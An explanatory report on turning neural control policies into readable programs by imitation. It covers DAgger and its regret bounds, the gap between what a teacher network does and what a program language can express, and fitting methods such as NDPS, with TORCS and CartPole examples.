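# Distilling a neural policy into a program by imitation, and the gap between what the teacher does and what the program can express

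## What does it mean to turn a neural policy into a program?

Programmatic reinforcement learning aims to control an agent, such as a robot or a simulated car, with a short program that people can read and check. Good programs are hard to find directly, so a common approach is to train a neural network on the task first and then look for a program that copies the network's decisions. The network is the teacher (many papers say "oracle" or "expert") and the program is the student.

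### Policies, costs and networks

At each moment the agent is in some state, which for a car might consist of its speed, its position on the road and its angle to the road. The agent takes an action, such as applying a certain amount of throttle, then enters a new state and receives a penalty. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or, when the latest sensor readings leave out too much, for each history of observations. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error.

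To compare policies one needs a single number for each. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, use the expected total cost:

J(π) = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ · c(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ]

Here π is the policy, sᵢ is the state at step i, c is the cost of one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. E is the average over all randomness, including the starting state. Lower J is better. Many papers maximize rewards instead, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.

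A neural policy is a network that takes in numbers describing the state, passes them through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, and outputs an action. The weights make such a policy hard to read. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated car using three layers of 600 units each, plus some smaller ones. If every unit in one of those layers feeds every unit in the next, the connections among the three layers alone have 720,000 weights, and no single weight represents a rule such as "ease off before the bend". Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, say the difficulty is identifying how the control logic relates to the network's structure.

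Proving that the steering never jerks is harder still, because a proof has to cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. One common type of unit switches between two linear behaviours depending on its input, so in the worst case the number of cases doubles with each unit. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes verifying such networks as typically very inefficient, if feasible at all.

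### What a program language is

A program language, in this field, is a small grammar that fixes which programs count as policies. Qiu and Zhu use about the smallest one that is still useful:

```
E ::= C | if B then C else E
B ::= θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ ≥ 0
```

The vertical bar means "or". A program E is either a single controller C or a conditional that runs C when a test B holds and another program E when it fails. Because E appears in its own definition, a program can chain any number of tests. Each test compares a weighted sum of the sensor readings x with zero. To write a program, one expands the symbols until only concrete code remains, then picks values for the constants θ. Π is the set of all policies that a language can express, and a policy in Π is called a programmatic policy.

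Some useful programs are tiny. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, report a program that gets the maximum score of 500 with one test:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular velocity > 0
then Left else Right
```

Positive numbers stand for rightward motion and tilt, so this is a common-sense rule that pushes the cart to the right, under the pole, when the pole leans and swings to the right.

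Larger tasks usually need more guidance than a grammar alone gives. A sketch is a partly filled template that narrows the language for one task. For example, an engineer might expect that a car needs a few standard controllers, but not know how to tune them or when to switch between them. The engineer can write the controllers into the sketch and leave the tuning and switching conditions open.

### A program that works the accelerator

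Several of the best-known experiments use TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, an open-source program that models traction, aerodynamics and fuel consumption. According to the competition manual by Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi (2013), *Simulated Car Racing Championship*, the simulator sends new sensor readings about every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, and the controller must reply with an action. In the policy-learning experiments, a car with 29 sensors drives alone on a track, and researchers usually report its lap time. The training reward increases with speed along the track and decreases with sideways motion and distance from the centre line.

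The controllers in these programs are mostly of one type. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller pushes a measured quantity towards a target. Its output is the sum of three terms: one proportional to the present error, one proportional to the accumulated recent error, and one that resists rapid change. Three coefficients set the weight of each term. For readings o and a target ε, *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the step-by-step version for TORCS as

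K_p(ε − oᵢ) + K_i Σⱼ(ε − oⱼ) + K_d(oᵢ₋₁ − oᵢ),

where the sum runs over a fixed window of recent readings.

The 2018 paper by Verma and colleagues contains a complete accelerator policy built from such controllers. In slightly simplified notation it is:

```
if TrackPos < 0.001 and TrackPos > −0.001
then PID(RPM, target 0.44)
else PID(RPM, target 0.40)

PID(RPM, target) =   3.97 · (target − RPM now)
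                  +  0.01 · (sum of target − RPM over the last five readings)
                  + 48.79 · (previous RPM − RPM now)
```

The program uses two of the 29 sensors. RPM is the rescaled engine speed, and TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line, with 0 on the line and ±1 at the edges of the track. The program aims for a slightly higher engine speed when the car is centred than when it isn't.

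On a road ten metres wide, 0.001 is five millimetres, so the lower target probably applies for nearly the whole lap. When the car is off-centre and the engine reading is 0.38, the proportional term is 3.97 × 0.02, or about 0.08, and the accumulated error adds 0.001. If the reading has held steady, the pedal goes down by 8% of its travel. If it has just fallen from 0.39, the last term adds 0.49 and the pedal goes more than halfway down. If it has just risen from 0.37, the same term subtracts 0.49 and the throttle closes. The program therefore mostly resists changes in engine speed, which nobody could work out by hand from 720,000 weights.

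The 2019 paper by Verma and colleagues contains a program with exactly the same structure, found by a different method. Compared with the earlier program, its band around the centre line is eleven times wider and its coefficients are similar. Its targets are 0.45 and 0.39.

### Trees and state machines

Switched controllers are one of several languages for these programs, and decision trees are another. *MAVIPER* (2022) defines a decision tree as one in which each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff and each leaf holds an action. To choose an action, one starts at the root and follows the results of the comparisons down to a leaf, so the tree can be written as nested if-else statements. A standard tree tests only one feature at a time, whereas Qiu and Zhu's grammar allows tests on a weighted sum of features.

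A state machine adds memory through a finite number of modes, each with its own action or controller, and conditions for switching between them. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car leaving a tight parking space. In one mode, the car drives forward with the wheels turned left. When the gap to the car in front shrinks to 0.30, it switches to a mode that reverses with the wheels turned right. The two modes alternate until the way out is clear, and then another mode straightens the car. The same distance reading can lead to different actions depending on the current mode, which a plain decision tree over the current readings cannot do.

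### Why anyone wants the program

People want policies written as programs because they hope to read them, prove things about them and transfer them to new settings. An engineer can read a short program, see which sensors matter and change a constant by hand. Long programs are harder to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always trace the tests that led a deep tree to an action, but cannot carry out the whole computation. Proof tools built for ordinary software also work on programmatic policies. According to *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), this matters especially in industrial settings, where neural networks usually cannot offer formal guarantees. People also hope that a simple policy will still work on a track it was not trained on, because it had less room to memorise the old one. Rajabpour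 and colleagues dispute how much of the reported advantage in transfer comes from the programs themselves.

### Why not search for the program directly?

The obvious way to find a program that performs well on a task is to try many and keep the best. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) describes the standard version, local search. The search starts from a random program, makes variants by replacing one randomly chosen part in each, runs every variant on the task, and moves to the best. When no variant improves on the current program, the search restarts from a different one.

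A small edit to a program's text can leave its behaviour unchanged or seriously disrupt it, as the accelerator program shows. Adding a third condition to its test, "and TrackPos < 2", changes nothing as long as the car is on the road. If that "and" is changed to "or", the test is always true, so the car aims for the higher engine speed all the way round. Swapping the two readings in the last line of the PID formula makes the controller open the throttle because the engine is speeding up. Moraes and Lelis stress that a search can spend much of its budget re-testing the same behaviour written in different ways. Verma and colleagues (2018) stress the opposite problem, that the reward varies irregularly between neighbouring programs.

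Networks avoid this problem because their weights are continuous. The gradient gives a direction in which to adjust each weight, and training follows it in small steps. A program's shape can't be adjusted this way, because there is no halfway point between "and" and "or". Its constants can still be tuned, but only once somebody has fixed the shape, and Qiu and Zhu note that a reinforcement learning run for a single shape may take millions of steps in the environment.

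Direct search is still possible. Hu and colleagues blend many program shapes into one smooth mixture that has a gradient, but must then extract a single program from it. Language models can now propose whole control programs. These proposals rarely solve the task unchanged, so Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025), in *InnateCoder*, break them into pieces and search over combinations of the pieces. Constants remain a weak point, and *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticises earlier systems of this type for leaving the language model to guess them.

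A teacher makes it easier to search for a program because it supplies a target action for each state. A one-minute lap at 20 milliseconds a step contains about 3,000 decisions, and the lap's total cost does not show which of them was the mistake. With a trained network's action for each of the 3,000 states, one can score a candidate program by adding up how far its actions are from the network's. This sum is a simple imitation loss, and computing it does not require another lap, as *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) emphasises. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes this as turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning, for which there are good tools. However, the program, or student, drifts into states that the teacher never visits, a problem that DAgger, the usual imitation procedure, is designed to handle.

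### Two gaps

The teacher's policy may not be in Π. Researchers call this the representation gap, and it depends on the language and the teacher, not on the score. A policy is realizable if some program in Π reproduces it exactly. Suppose the teacher is the CartPole program above and the language is ordinary decision trees. The teacher's boundary between "left" and "right" is slanted because it depends on four readings at once, but each split in a tree can use only one reading. A bigger tree can approximate the slanted boundary with smaller steps, but no finite tree matches it exactly.

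The performance gap is J(student) − J(teacher), or how much worse the finished program does on the task. Verma and colleagues call it the distillation gap in their 2019 paper. It can be caused by a representation gap, a search that stops at a poor program, or a set of labelled states that omits important ones. Collecting more labels from the teacher may fix the last problem, but it doesn't expand what the language can express. The performance gap can also be zero when the representation gap is not. For example, the staircase tree may balance the pole as long as its teacher does if either push works in the few states where they disagree.

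A wrong action matters far more in some states than in others. Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if a wrong action there forfeits all later reward, as when a pole is about to hit the ground. They construct a small example in which the teacher earns a reward of T over T steps and the language contains just two programs, "always left" and "always right". "Always left" disagrees with the teacher in a share of states that shrinks towards zero as T grows, but it earns nothing. The share for "always right" does not shrink, yet that program earns less than one point below the teacher. When T is 300, choosing the program with fewer mismatches would therefore select "always left", which earns 0, over "always right", which earns more than 299.

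## How does DAgger pass a teacher's behaviour to a student?

The simplest way to copy a teacher, called behaviour cloning, is to let it do the task, record each state and the action it took there, and fit a program to the recording. This treats the states as independent of the student's choices, which is reasonable for an image classifier, but in a control task each action helps determine the next state.

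### Why plain copying fails

Suppose a network drives so well that it never strays more than half a metre from the centre line. The recording then contains thousands of states near the line and none near the grass. If the student takes a bend slightly wide, it enters a state unlike any in the recording. The fitted formula still produces an action, but no recorded example guides it, and it may push the car further out, where the recording is even less useful.

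Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) trained a linear controller to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart by copying a person. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and the controller did not learn from them how to recover from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so students trained to copy it often got stuck right up against one, a position that the recording did not cover.

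Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors compound, and that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. In the 2011 paper the result reads

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε.

T is the number of steps in a run. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is here the sum of these costs over the run, without the discount γ, so it is at most T. The error rate ε is the probability that the student's action differs from the teacher's in a state picked at random from the teacher's runs. The probability that the student departs from the teacher's action during a run is at most Tε, and after that it can incur a cost of 1 on each of up to T steps. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

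With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. No policy can cost more than that, so the bound rules nothing out. A student that agrees with the teacher 99% of the time can fail completely, for instance if it always makes its one mistake per run at the first step and cannot recover.

Milder cases are bad too. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own last prediction as input for the next. The expected number of wrong predictions is

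T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε),

which comes to about 29 out of 100 for the same T and ε. If the slips did not affect one another, it would be 1.

### The algorithm, line by line

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the teacher's answers in the states that the student reaches. In this report's terms the algorithm is:

```
1  D ← empty dataset
2  π̂₁ ← any program in Π
3  for i = 1 to N:
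4      πᵢ ← teacher with probability βᵢ, otherwise π̂ᵢ
5      run πᵢ for T steps, one or more times
6      Dᵢ ← each state visited, with the teacher's action there
7      D ← D together with Dᵢ
8      π̂ᵢ₊₁ ← program in Π fitted to D
9  return the π̂ᵢ that does best on validation runs
```

While the algorithm collects data, line 4 sends the car the teacher's action with probability βᵢ at each step and the student's action otherwise. Usually, β₁ = 1 and βᵢ = 0 in every later round. The first round is then plain copying of the teacher, so the arbitrary choice in line 2 is harmless, and in later rounds the student alone controls the car.

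The teacher's control can also decrease gradually, with βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹ for some p below 1. In Super Mario Bros., where stages are about 4,250 long, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 per stage with p = 0.5 and 2,980 with the usual setting. Ross and colleagues suspect that under the usual setting, early students got Mario stuck and filled the dataset with examples from that one spot, whereas a teacher with occasional control got him moving again. Learning was much slower with p = 0.9.

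Line 6 is the main difference from plain copying. When the student drifts towards the grass, the algorithm records how the teacher would steer from there but doesn't apply that steering to the car. The next student can therefore learn from examples of recovery.

Line 7 keeps all the old data so that a student fitted to the latest mistakes still has to handle the earlier states. Line 9 picks the best student, which may not be the last one. On the kart track, with one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the student almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

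### Regret, and what it guarantees

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, which studies decisions made in rounds. In each round, the learner chooses a policy before seeing that round's loss function. For DAgger, the loss function ℓᵢ(π) is the average imitation loss of a policy π on the states visited in round i.

Follow-the-leader means always choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. DAgger does this in line 8, because the loss on the pooled dataset is the sum of the losses from each round.

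Regret is the difference between the learner's loss and the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. Averaged over N rounds, and with the student driving alone, it is

γ_N = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − ε_N,

where ε_N = min over π in Π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

So ε_N is the lowest loss any program in the language achieves on all the states collected. It is zero for a realizable teacher, but otherwise it may stay positive no matter how many rounds DAgger runs. A method is no-regret if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows.

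ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is student i's loss on the states it reaches itself, which are the states it has to handle. The average of these N losses is ε_N + γ_N, so at least one student has a loss of no more than ε_N + γ_N on its own runs.

A further quantity, u, converts mismatches into cost. Suppose the student is in some state and takes one action, after which the teacher takes over for the rest of the run. Then u is the most that this one action can add to the total cost, compared with having the teacher act from that state on. If the teacher can straighten the car within a few steps, u is small. If a single wrong action can wreck the car, u can be as large as T. The result is

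J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with T. It holds for the best of the students, provided the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT.

The proof replaces the teacher with the student one step at a time. Let Hₜ be the hybrid in which the student acts for the first t steps and the teacher for the rest. H₀ is the teacher alone and H_T is the student alone, so

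J(student) − J(teacher) = [J(H₁) − J(H₀)] + [J(H₂) − J(H₁)] + … + [J(H_T) − J(H_{T−1})],

because all the terms in between cancel. The hybrids Hₜ and Hₜ₋₁ are identical for the first t − 1 steps, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. At step t the student acts in one and the teacher in the other, and from then on the teacher acts in both. Their costs differ only if student and teacher disagree at step t, and then by at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step of the student's own run. Summed over the T steps, this gives uT times the student's error rate on its own states. That rate is at most ε_N + γ_N, and with enough rounds uTγ_N is no more than a constant.

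With T = 100, u = 5 and ε_N = 0.01, the bound on the extra cost is about 5 plus the constant, compared with 100 for plain copying. However, an error rate of 0.01 is harder to reach with DAgger, because a single program has to match the teacher on the states that all the students visited, while plain copying only requires a match on the teacher's own runs.

A large u removes the advantage. Bastani and colleagues point out that critical states can make u grow in proportion to T. With u = 100, the second bound is as vacuous as the first.

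### What a neural teacher adds

The bound above assumes unlimited runs in every round. With only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of u²T² rounds. For u = 5 and T = 100, that is 250,000 rounds before constants, each with at least 100 states to label. They expect a sharper analysis would lower this number, and in practice they stopped after 20 rounds. Even so, 20 laps of Super Tux Kart produce about 20,000 images, and a person has to give the correct steering for each one while the student policy controls the kart.

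A trained network has no such limit. One can run it in any state, as often as one likes, with little computing. Many networks also estimate the value of each action. Bastani and colleagues use these estimates in a variant called Q-DAgger, which gives more weight to states where mistakes do more harm.

The network outputs an action in every state, but that action may be poor. A network that learned to drive near the centre line may have had little practice at rejoining the road backwards, and a student can easily end up in that position. Poor recovery by the teacher makes u large, so more labels don't fix the problem. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar findings for language models, where a teacher model scores a student model's text. The teacher's guidance becomes less effective as the text gets longer, and it can reinforce meaningless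 repetition.

### What breaks when the student is a program

The guarantee depends on γ_N shrinking, which Ross and colleagues ensure for follow-the-leader by assuming that the loss is strongly convex. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two parameter settings is never more than the average of their losses. It is strongly convex if it curves upwards everywhere at no less than some fixed positive rate. One more batch of data then moves the minimum of the total loss only slightly, so the leader changes little between rounds and the average regret falls roughly as 1/N. The loss for the kart's linear controller is strongly convex because it combines squared error with a penalty on large weights.

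Programs with different structures can't be averaged, and even when a decision tree's structure is fixed, its number of mismatches with the teacher changes in jumps as a cutoff moves. Bastani and colleagues state that no online learning method for decision trees has the guarantees DAgger requires. They still use follow-the-leader as a heuristic, and their trees earned the same reward as the teacher networks on CartPole and a version of Pong.

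Suppose a car is on a straight road, the teacher always steers back towards the centre, and the language contains only two programs, "always steer left" and "always steer right". Under "always steer left", the car spends nearly the whole run on the left side of the road, where the teacher's label is "right". DAgger therefore switches to "always steer right", which produces a run of mostly "left" labels, and the two programs keep alternating. Every student disagrees with the teacher in nearly every state it visits, yet either program disagrees with only about half of the pooled labels. The average regret therefore stays near one half, and the students do far worse than one would expect from ε_N.

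A better rule for choosing the next program would not help here, since both choices fail on the states they lead to. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for runs of three steps or more, there are tasks and policy classes for which no learner restricted to policies from the class can make its average regret vanish. The paper's remedy is to allow random mixtures of policies. A driver that tosses a coin at every step to choose between "left" and "right" disagrees with the teacher half the time, which matches the best program in hindsight. But a weighted mixture of many programs is much harder to read and check than a single program.

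Imitation is easier when the teacher is realizable, meaning that its policy is in Π. If every refit also matches all the labels exactly, any student that disagrees with the teacher on its own run produces a label that permanently rules that student out. If the language contains finitely many programs, there must eventually be no wrong ones left to try, although that could take a very long time.

### When is interaction worth it?

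The two classical bounds make DAgger look clearly better than plain copying, at least when u is small. Newer theory has complicated this for realizable teachers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study plain copying with the log loss, which penalizes a policy by the logarithm of 1/q when it gives the teacher's action probability q. For a deterministic teacher in Π, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the student's shortfall in reward is at most

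8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of recorded teacher runs, |Π| is the number of policies in the language, and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The bound depends on T only through R, which may grow with T. For a million programs, R = 100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most about 14.

The reason is easiest to see for deterministic programs, where the log loss rules out any program that mismatches a recorded action. Let p be the probability that a program disagrees with the teacher at least once in a run. The two produce the same run until they first disagree, so p is the same whichever one chooses the actions, and the shortfall is at most Rp. A program with a large p is unlikely to match the teacher throughout n recorded runs, so the programs that do match have a p of about log|Π|/n. The older bound starts from the error rate per step, and converting that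 rate to a bound on p makes the result looser by a factor of T.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction cannot improve on this in general. They construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method, interactive or not, falls short by an amount proportional to T/n, even though mistakes are easy to correct. DAgger can still do better when the policy has a separate rule for each time step. This exception doesn't cover most programs, because the same program runs at every step.

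Another exception is a teacher whose behaviour is complicated early in the run but easy to imitate afterwards. Foster and colleagues build a two-step task of this kind. A student trained only on recordings of the teacher has to learn the complicated first step, whereas one trained with DAgger can get that step wrong and learn the simple correction at the second.

These results measure data in whole teacher runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure it in labelled states instead, and by that measure interaction does help. In their version of DAgger, the student completes a run, the teacher labels one randomly chosen state from it, and the student updates at once. With N labels, the shortfall is at most about uT·log|Π|/N, compared with RT·log|Π|/N for plain copying. For R = 100 and u = 5, the interactive bound is 20 times smaller. The advantage disappears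 if a label in one of the student's states takes 20 times as much work to get as a recorded one, which is conceivable when the teacher is a person but not when it is a network.

The experiments used four simulated robot tasks, with 1,000 steps per run and trained networks as teachers. On several tasks, the interactive method matched or beat plain copying with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. When labels are easy to get, needing fewer of them probably helps mainly because each candidate program is quicker to score on a smaller dataset. The proof allows the student to be a random mixture of policies, so it doesn't cover a method that must output a single program every round.

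Noise in the teacher's actions strengthens the case for interaction. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the clean teacher is in Π but that a random action sometimes replaces the teacher's. A student that learns from recordings may then need a number of runs that grows exponentially with T to match the clean teacher. If the student can query the noisy teacher in its own states, and the type and amount of noise are known, a number that grows as T² is enough. With 10% noise, only about one 100-step recording in 38,000 has no corrupted action, and each corrupted action can throw the rest of the run off course. When the student chooses the actions, a corrupted label is still wrong but doesn't affect the rest of the run. Networks that choose their actions partly at random are noisy teachers in this sense, though one can often record the most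 probable action instead.

Continuous actions, such as throttle and steering, are a bigger problem for plain copying. The argument about p requires exact matches, but a student almost never reproduces a real-valued action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a smooth, deterministic student trained only on recordings can make errors that grow exponentially with T, even when the teacher is also smooth and deterministic and the system damps out disturbances on its own. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem.

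That theorem does not apply to many programmatic policies, because an if-then-else between controllers is not smooth and a PID controller uses past readings as well as the current state. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems that may be unstable, meaning that small disturbances can grow by themselves, as they do for a pole balanced on a cart. No method that learns only from the teacher's recordings can rule out exponential growth in such systems, whatever form the student takes.

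## How is a program fitted to the teacher's answers?

Most of the work in DAgger happens in one line, "program in Π fitted to D". For the kart's linear controller, that line was an ordinary regression. But a program has a structure as well as constants, so a fitting method has to propose structures, set the constants in each and decide which candidate to keep.

Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), from the 2018 paper by Verma and colleagues, does all of this in one loop. It produced the accelerator program shown earlier.

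### The NDPS loop

The user supplies a trained network and a sketch. For TORCS, the sketch allows PID controllers and if-then-else switches between them, with at most five nested "if"s. The search then runs as follows:

```
1   H ← histories from one lap by the teacher, with its actions
2   e ← program from a starting pool that earns the most reward
3   R ← reward of e
4   repeat:
5       (e′, R′) ← (e, R)
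6       H ← H plus histories from one lap by e, with the teacher's actions
7       E ← programs similar in structure to e
8       e ← program in E closest to the teacher on H
9       R ← reward of e
10  until R is no higher than R′
11  return e′
```

H contains histories because PID controllers use past readings. "Closest" in line 8 means having the smallest total distance from the teacher's answers, Σ ‖e(h) − teacher(h)‖, over all histories h in H.

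The result depends heavily on the starting program, so in line 2 NDPS collects a pool of programs that imitate the teacher well, runs each one on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward.

Line 6 is the step borrowed from DAgger, and it adds positions that only the program reaches.

Lines 7 and 8 need no driving, so only the winning candidate goes onto the track.

NDPS uses reward to pick the starting program, to decide after every round whether the new program replaces the old one, and to end the search at the first round without a gain. Ordinary DAgger relies on reward less, since it runs for a fixed number of rounds and uses validation runs only to pick a student at the end. Verma and colleagues describe the teacher as a guide to a program with high reward, whereas the usual goal of imitation learning is to match the teacher perfectly.

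Reward still has no influence inside line 8. If E contains a program that drives faster but copies the teacher slightly less well, NDPS never tries it. The stopping rule also ends the search after one bad round, even though the search might have recovered in the next.

### Templates and constants

Line 7 uses templates, which are programs whose numbers are still unknown. NDPS makes templates from the accelerator program by replacing the program's constants with parameters θ and cutting out a piece, such as the test on TrackPos. It then fills the hole with new pieces generated from the sketch's rules. One template might test a different sensor there, and another might join two tests with "or". Shorter templates come first.

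Each template then needs values for θ. NDPS mainly uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the distances measured so far and uses it to choose the next values to try. It needs no gradient, only the ability to compute the distance for given constants. On the Aalborg track, this produced a steering program with a single controller and no branches:

```
steer =  0.97 · (0 − TrackPos now)
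      +  0.05 · (sum of 0 − TrackPos over the last five readings)
      + 49.98 · (previous TrackPos − TrackPos now)
```

The other fitting method uses an SMT solver, which solves logical constraints on numbers. Each history adds one constraint, that the program's output must match the teacher's action to within a fixed error. Because the teacher is imperfect, the solver may break some constraints, and it chooses the program's constants to maximize the total weight of those it satisfies. This method scales badly when actions are continuous, and Verma and colleagues did not use it for TORCS.

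On three classic tasks with two or three possible actions, the solver did much better than Bayesian optimization. Its CartPole program earned an average reward of 183 out of a possible 200, compared with 143 for Bayesian optimization and 198 for the teacher. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the scores were −108, −144 and −85, in the same order. With so few actions, a small change in a constant often changes no action, so the distance gives Bayesian optimization little information and the search gets stuck more easily.

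The two versions had the same teacher but set constants differently, and their CartPole scores differed by 40 points. The fitting step can therefore cause a large performance gap even when the language contains a better program.

### Lap times and ablations

Verma and colleagues ran NDPS on two TORCS tracks, CG-Speedway-1 and the harder Aalborg, and repeated the search with one component removed at a time. Times are averages over a three-lap race, and "none" means that a 12-hour search found no program able to finish the race.

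| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without branching | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | none |
| NDPS without the program's own histories | none | none |
| NDPS without a sketch | none | none |

The NDPS program is 13% slower than its teacher on the first track and 45% slower on the second, Aalborg, where it loses 49 seconds. We can't tell from these lap times how much of that loss comes from the language and how much from the search.

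Removing the teacher more than doubles the lap time on the easy track and leaves no usable program on the hard one. This supports the idea that it is easier to search for a program that imitates a good driver than for one that earns a high reward over a whole lap.

On CG-Speedway-1, search without a teacher produced a slow car that finished, but NDPS produced no car that finished when the teacher labeled only situations from its own driving. Verma and colleagues attribute this failure to the weakness of plain copying that DAgger addresses.

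The sketch matters because the full policy language contains so many programs that a random one has almost no chance of completing a lap. A person who knew that PID controllers suit the job wrote the sketch, and so did part of the work before the search began.

Branching helped much less. It saved about six seconds on Aalborg and 0.04 seconds on CG-Speedway-1, where different starting positions alone can change a lap time by up to a second. The accelerator program for CG-Speedway-1 has a band around the centre line ten times narrower than in the program shown earlier, so one of its two branches hardly ever runs and branching makes little difference. NDPS is supposed to prefer the program with fewer "if"s when two lap times are within a second of each other, so it would have dropped the branch if the full search had found the simpler program.

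The table has one entry per setting and no measure of how much results vary between repeated searches. The timeouts and the doubled lap time are effects too large to depend much on this variation, but the six-second difference on Aalborg may depend on it.

### Editing a program piece by piece

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* also searches near the current program, but uses exhaustive edits instead of templates. At each position in the program, the method tries replacing the existing expression with every expression of the same type, such as a number or a test, up to a fixed depth. The new expression can contain the old one, so after several rounds the program can be far larger than any single search could produce. Large single searches take a lot of computation. In one experiment, searching to depth five meant evaluating about as many programs as 20 rounds at depth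 four.

The main task was to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it by applying torque at its base. The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 24 units. The training data began with five runs by the teacher, and each round added two runs by the latest program, labelled by the teacher. After four rounds the method had found a program that could swing the pendulum up and balance it:

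```
torque = sin θ · cos(exp(sign(ω + exp(cos θ)² − 1)))
```

Here θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. The paper calls its programs simple and interpretable, but this one takes some algebra. Apart from the borderline case of zero, the sign function returns only 1 or −1, so the outer cosine is either cos(e) ≈ −0.91 or cos(1/e) ≈ 0.93. The program is a switch between two controllers:

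```
if ω + exp(cos θ)² > 1
then torque = −0.91 · sin θ
else torque =  0.93 · sin θ
```

Near the upright position, the test holds unless ω is below about −6.4, and the torque then pushes against the lean. Writing this as an "if" does not lower the imitation loss, so the search did not favor the readable version.

By round 56 the program had grown to 121 tokens, counting function calls and their arguments. It resembled the network more closely, but its reward was only slightly higher. Unlike NDPS, this method doesn't test the program's reward between rounds, so the program could keep getting harder to read as it copied the network more closely.

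The same paper tested a realizable teacher, a handwritten program in the student's own language. After about ten rounds, the student could swing the pendulum up from any starting state, but it had not recovered the teacher's program. According to the paper, this was probably because the data contained few observations from some parts of the state space. A search may therefore return a different program that fits the available labels well, even when an exact copy of the teacher exists in the language.

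### Growing rules from the labelled states

Some methods build the program directly from the data instead of editing an existing one. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) builds the student one rule at a time in Prolog, a language of logical rules. Each rule has an action and the conditions for taking it, such as where the key or the door is. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the action.

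One test task, with two rooms, a key and a door, has only 16,944 reachable states, so the method could query the teacher on every one. Labelling every state makes DAgger unnecessary, because the student cannot reach an unlabelled state. For tasks with too many states to list, the method uses a DAgger loop.

A later stage edits the rules and keeps an edit only if it increases the exact expected reward. The finished programs earned the highest possible reward in every run, although this result reflects the edits as well as the imitation. On CartPole, which has no objects for the rules to describe, the programs earned less than decision trees.

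For continuous actions, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) grows a tree that differs from the standard design in two ways. Its tests are "oblique", meaning they use weighted sums of readings, and each leaf contains a linear formula for every action instead of a fixed value.

To find a test, ORCAID draws many random planes, each through a handful of recorded states. For each plane, it fits linear formulas to the states on either side and measures the remaining squared error. If the best plane still leaves too much error, an evolutionary search adjusts that plane's weights. ORCAID then drops readings that contribute little to the formulas and merges neighbouring regions that can share a formula. The result is a short list of if-then rules.

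In Mountain Car with continuous acceleration, one distilled program used two rules. With position and velocity readings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the program sets the acceleration to 0.8·position + 0.4 in one region and to 0.6·position − 0.5·velocity − 0.9 everywhere else. Three oblique tests define the boundary between the regions. The program performed as well as its teacher.

Unlike plain copying, ORCAID groups the states from the teacher's runs into clusters, so that states the teacher visits often do not dominate the fit. It then adds random noise to the cluster centres and records the teacher's action in each resulting state, so the first dataset already includes states slightly off the teacher's path.

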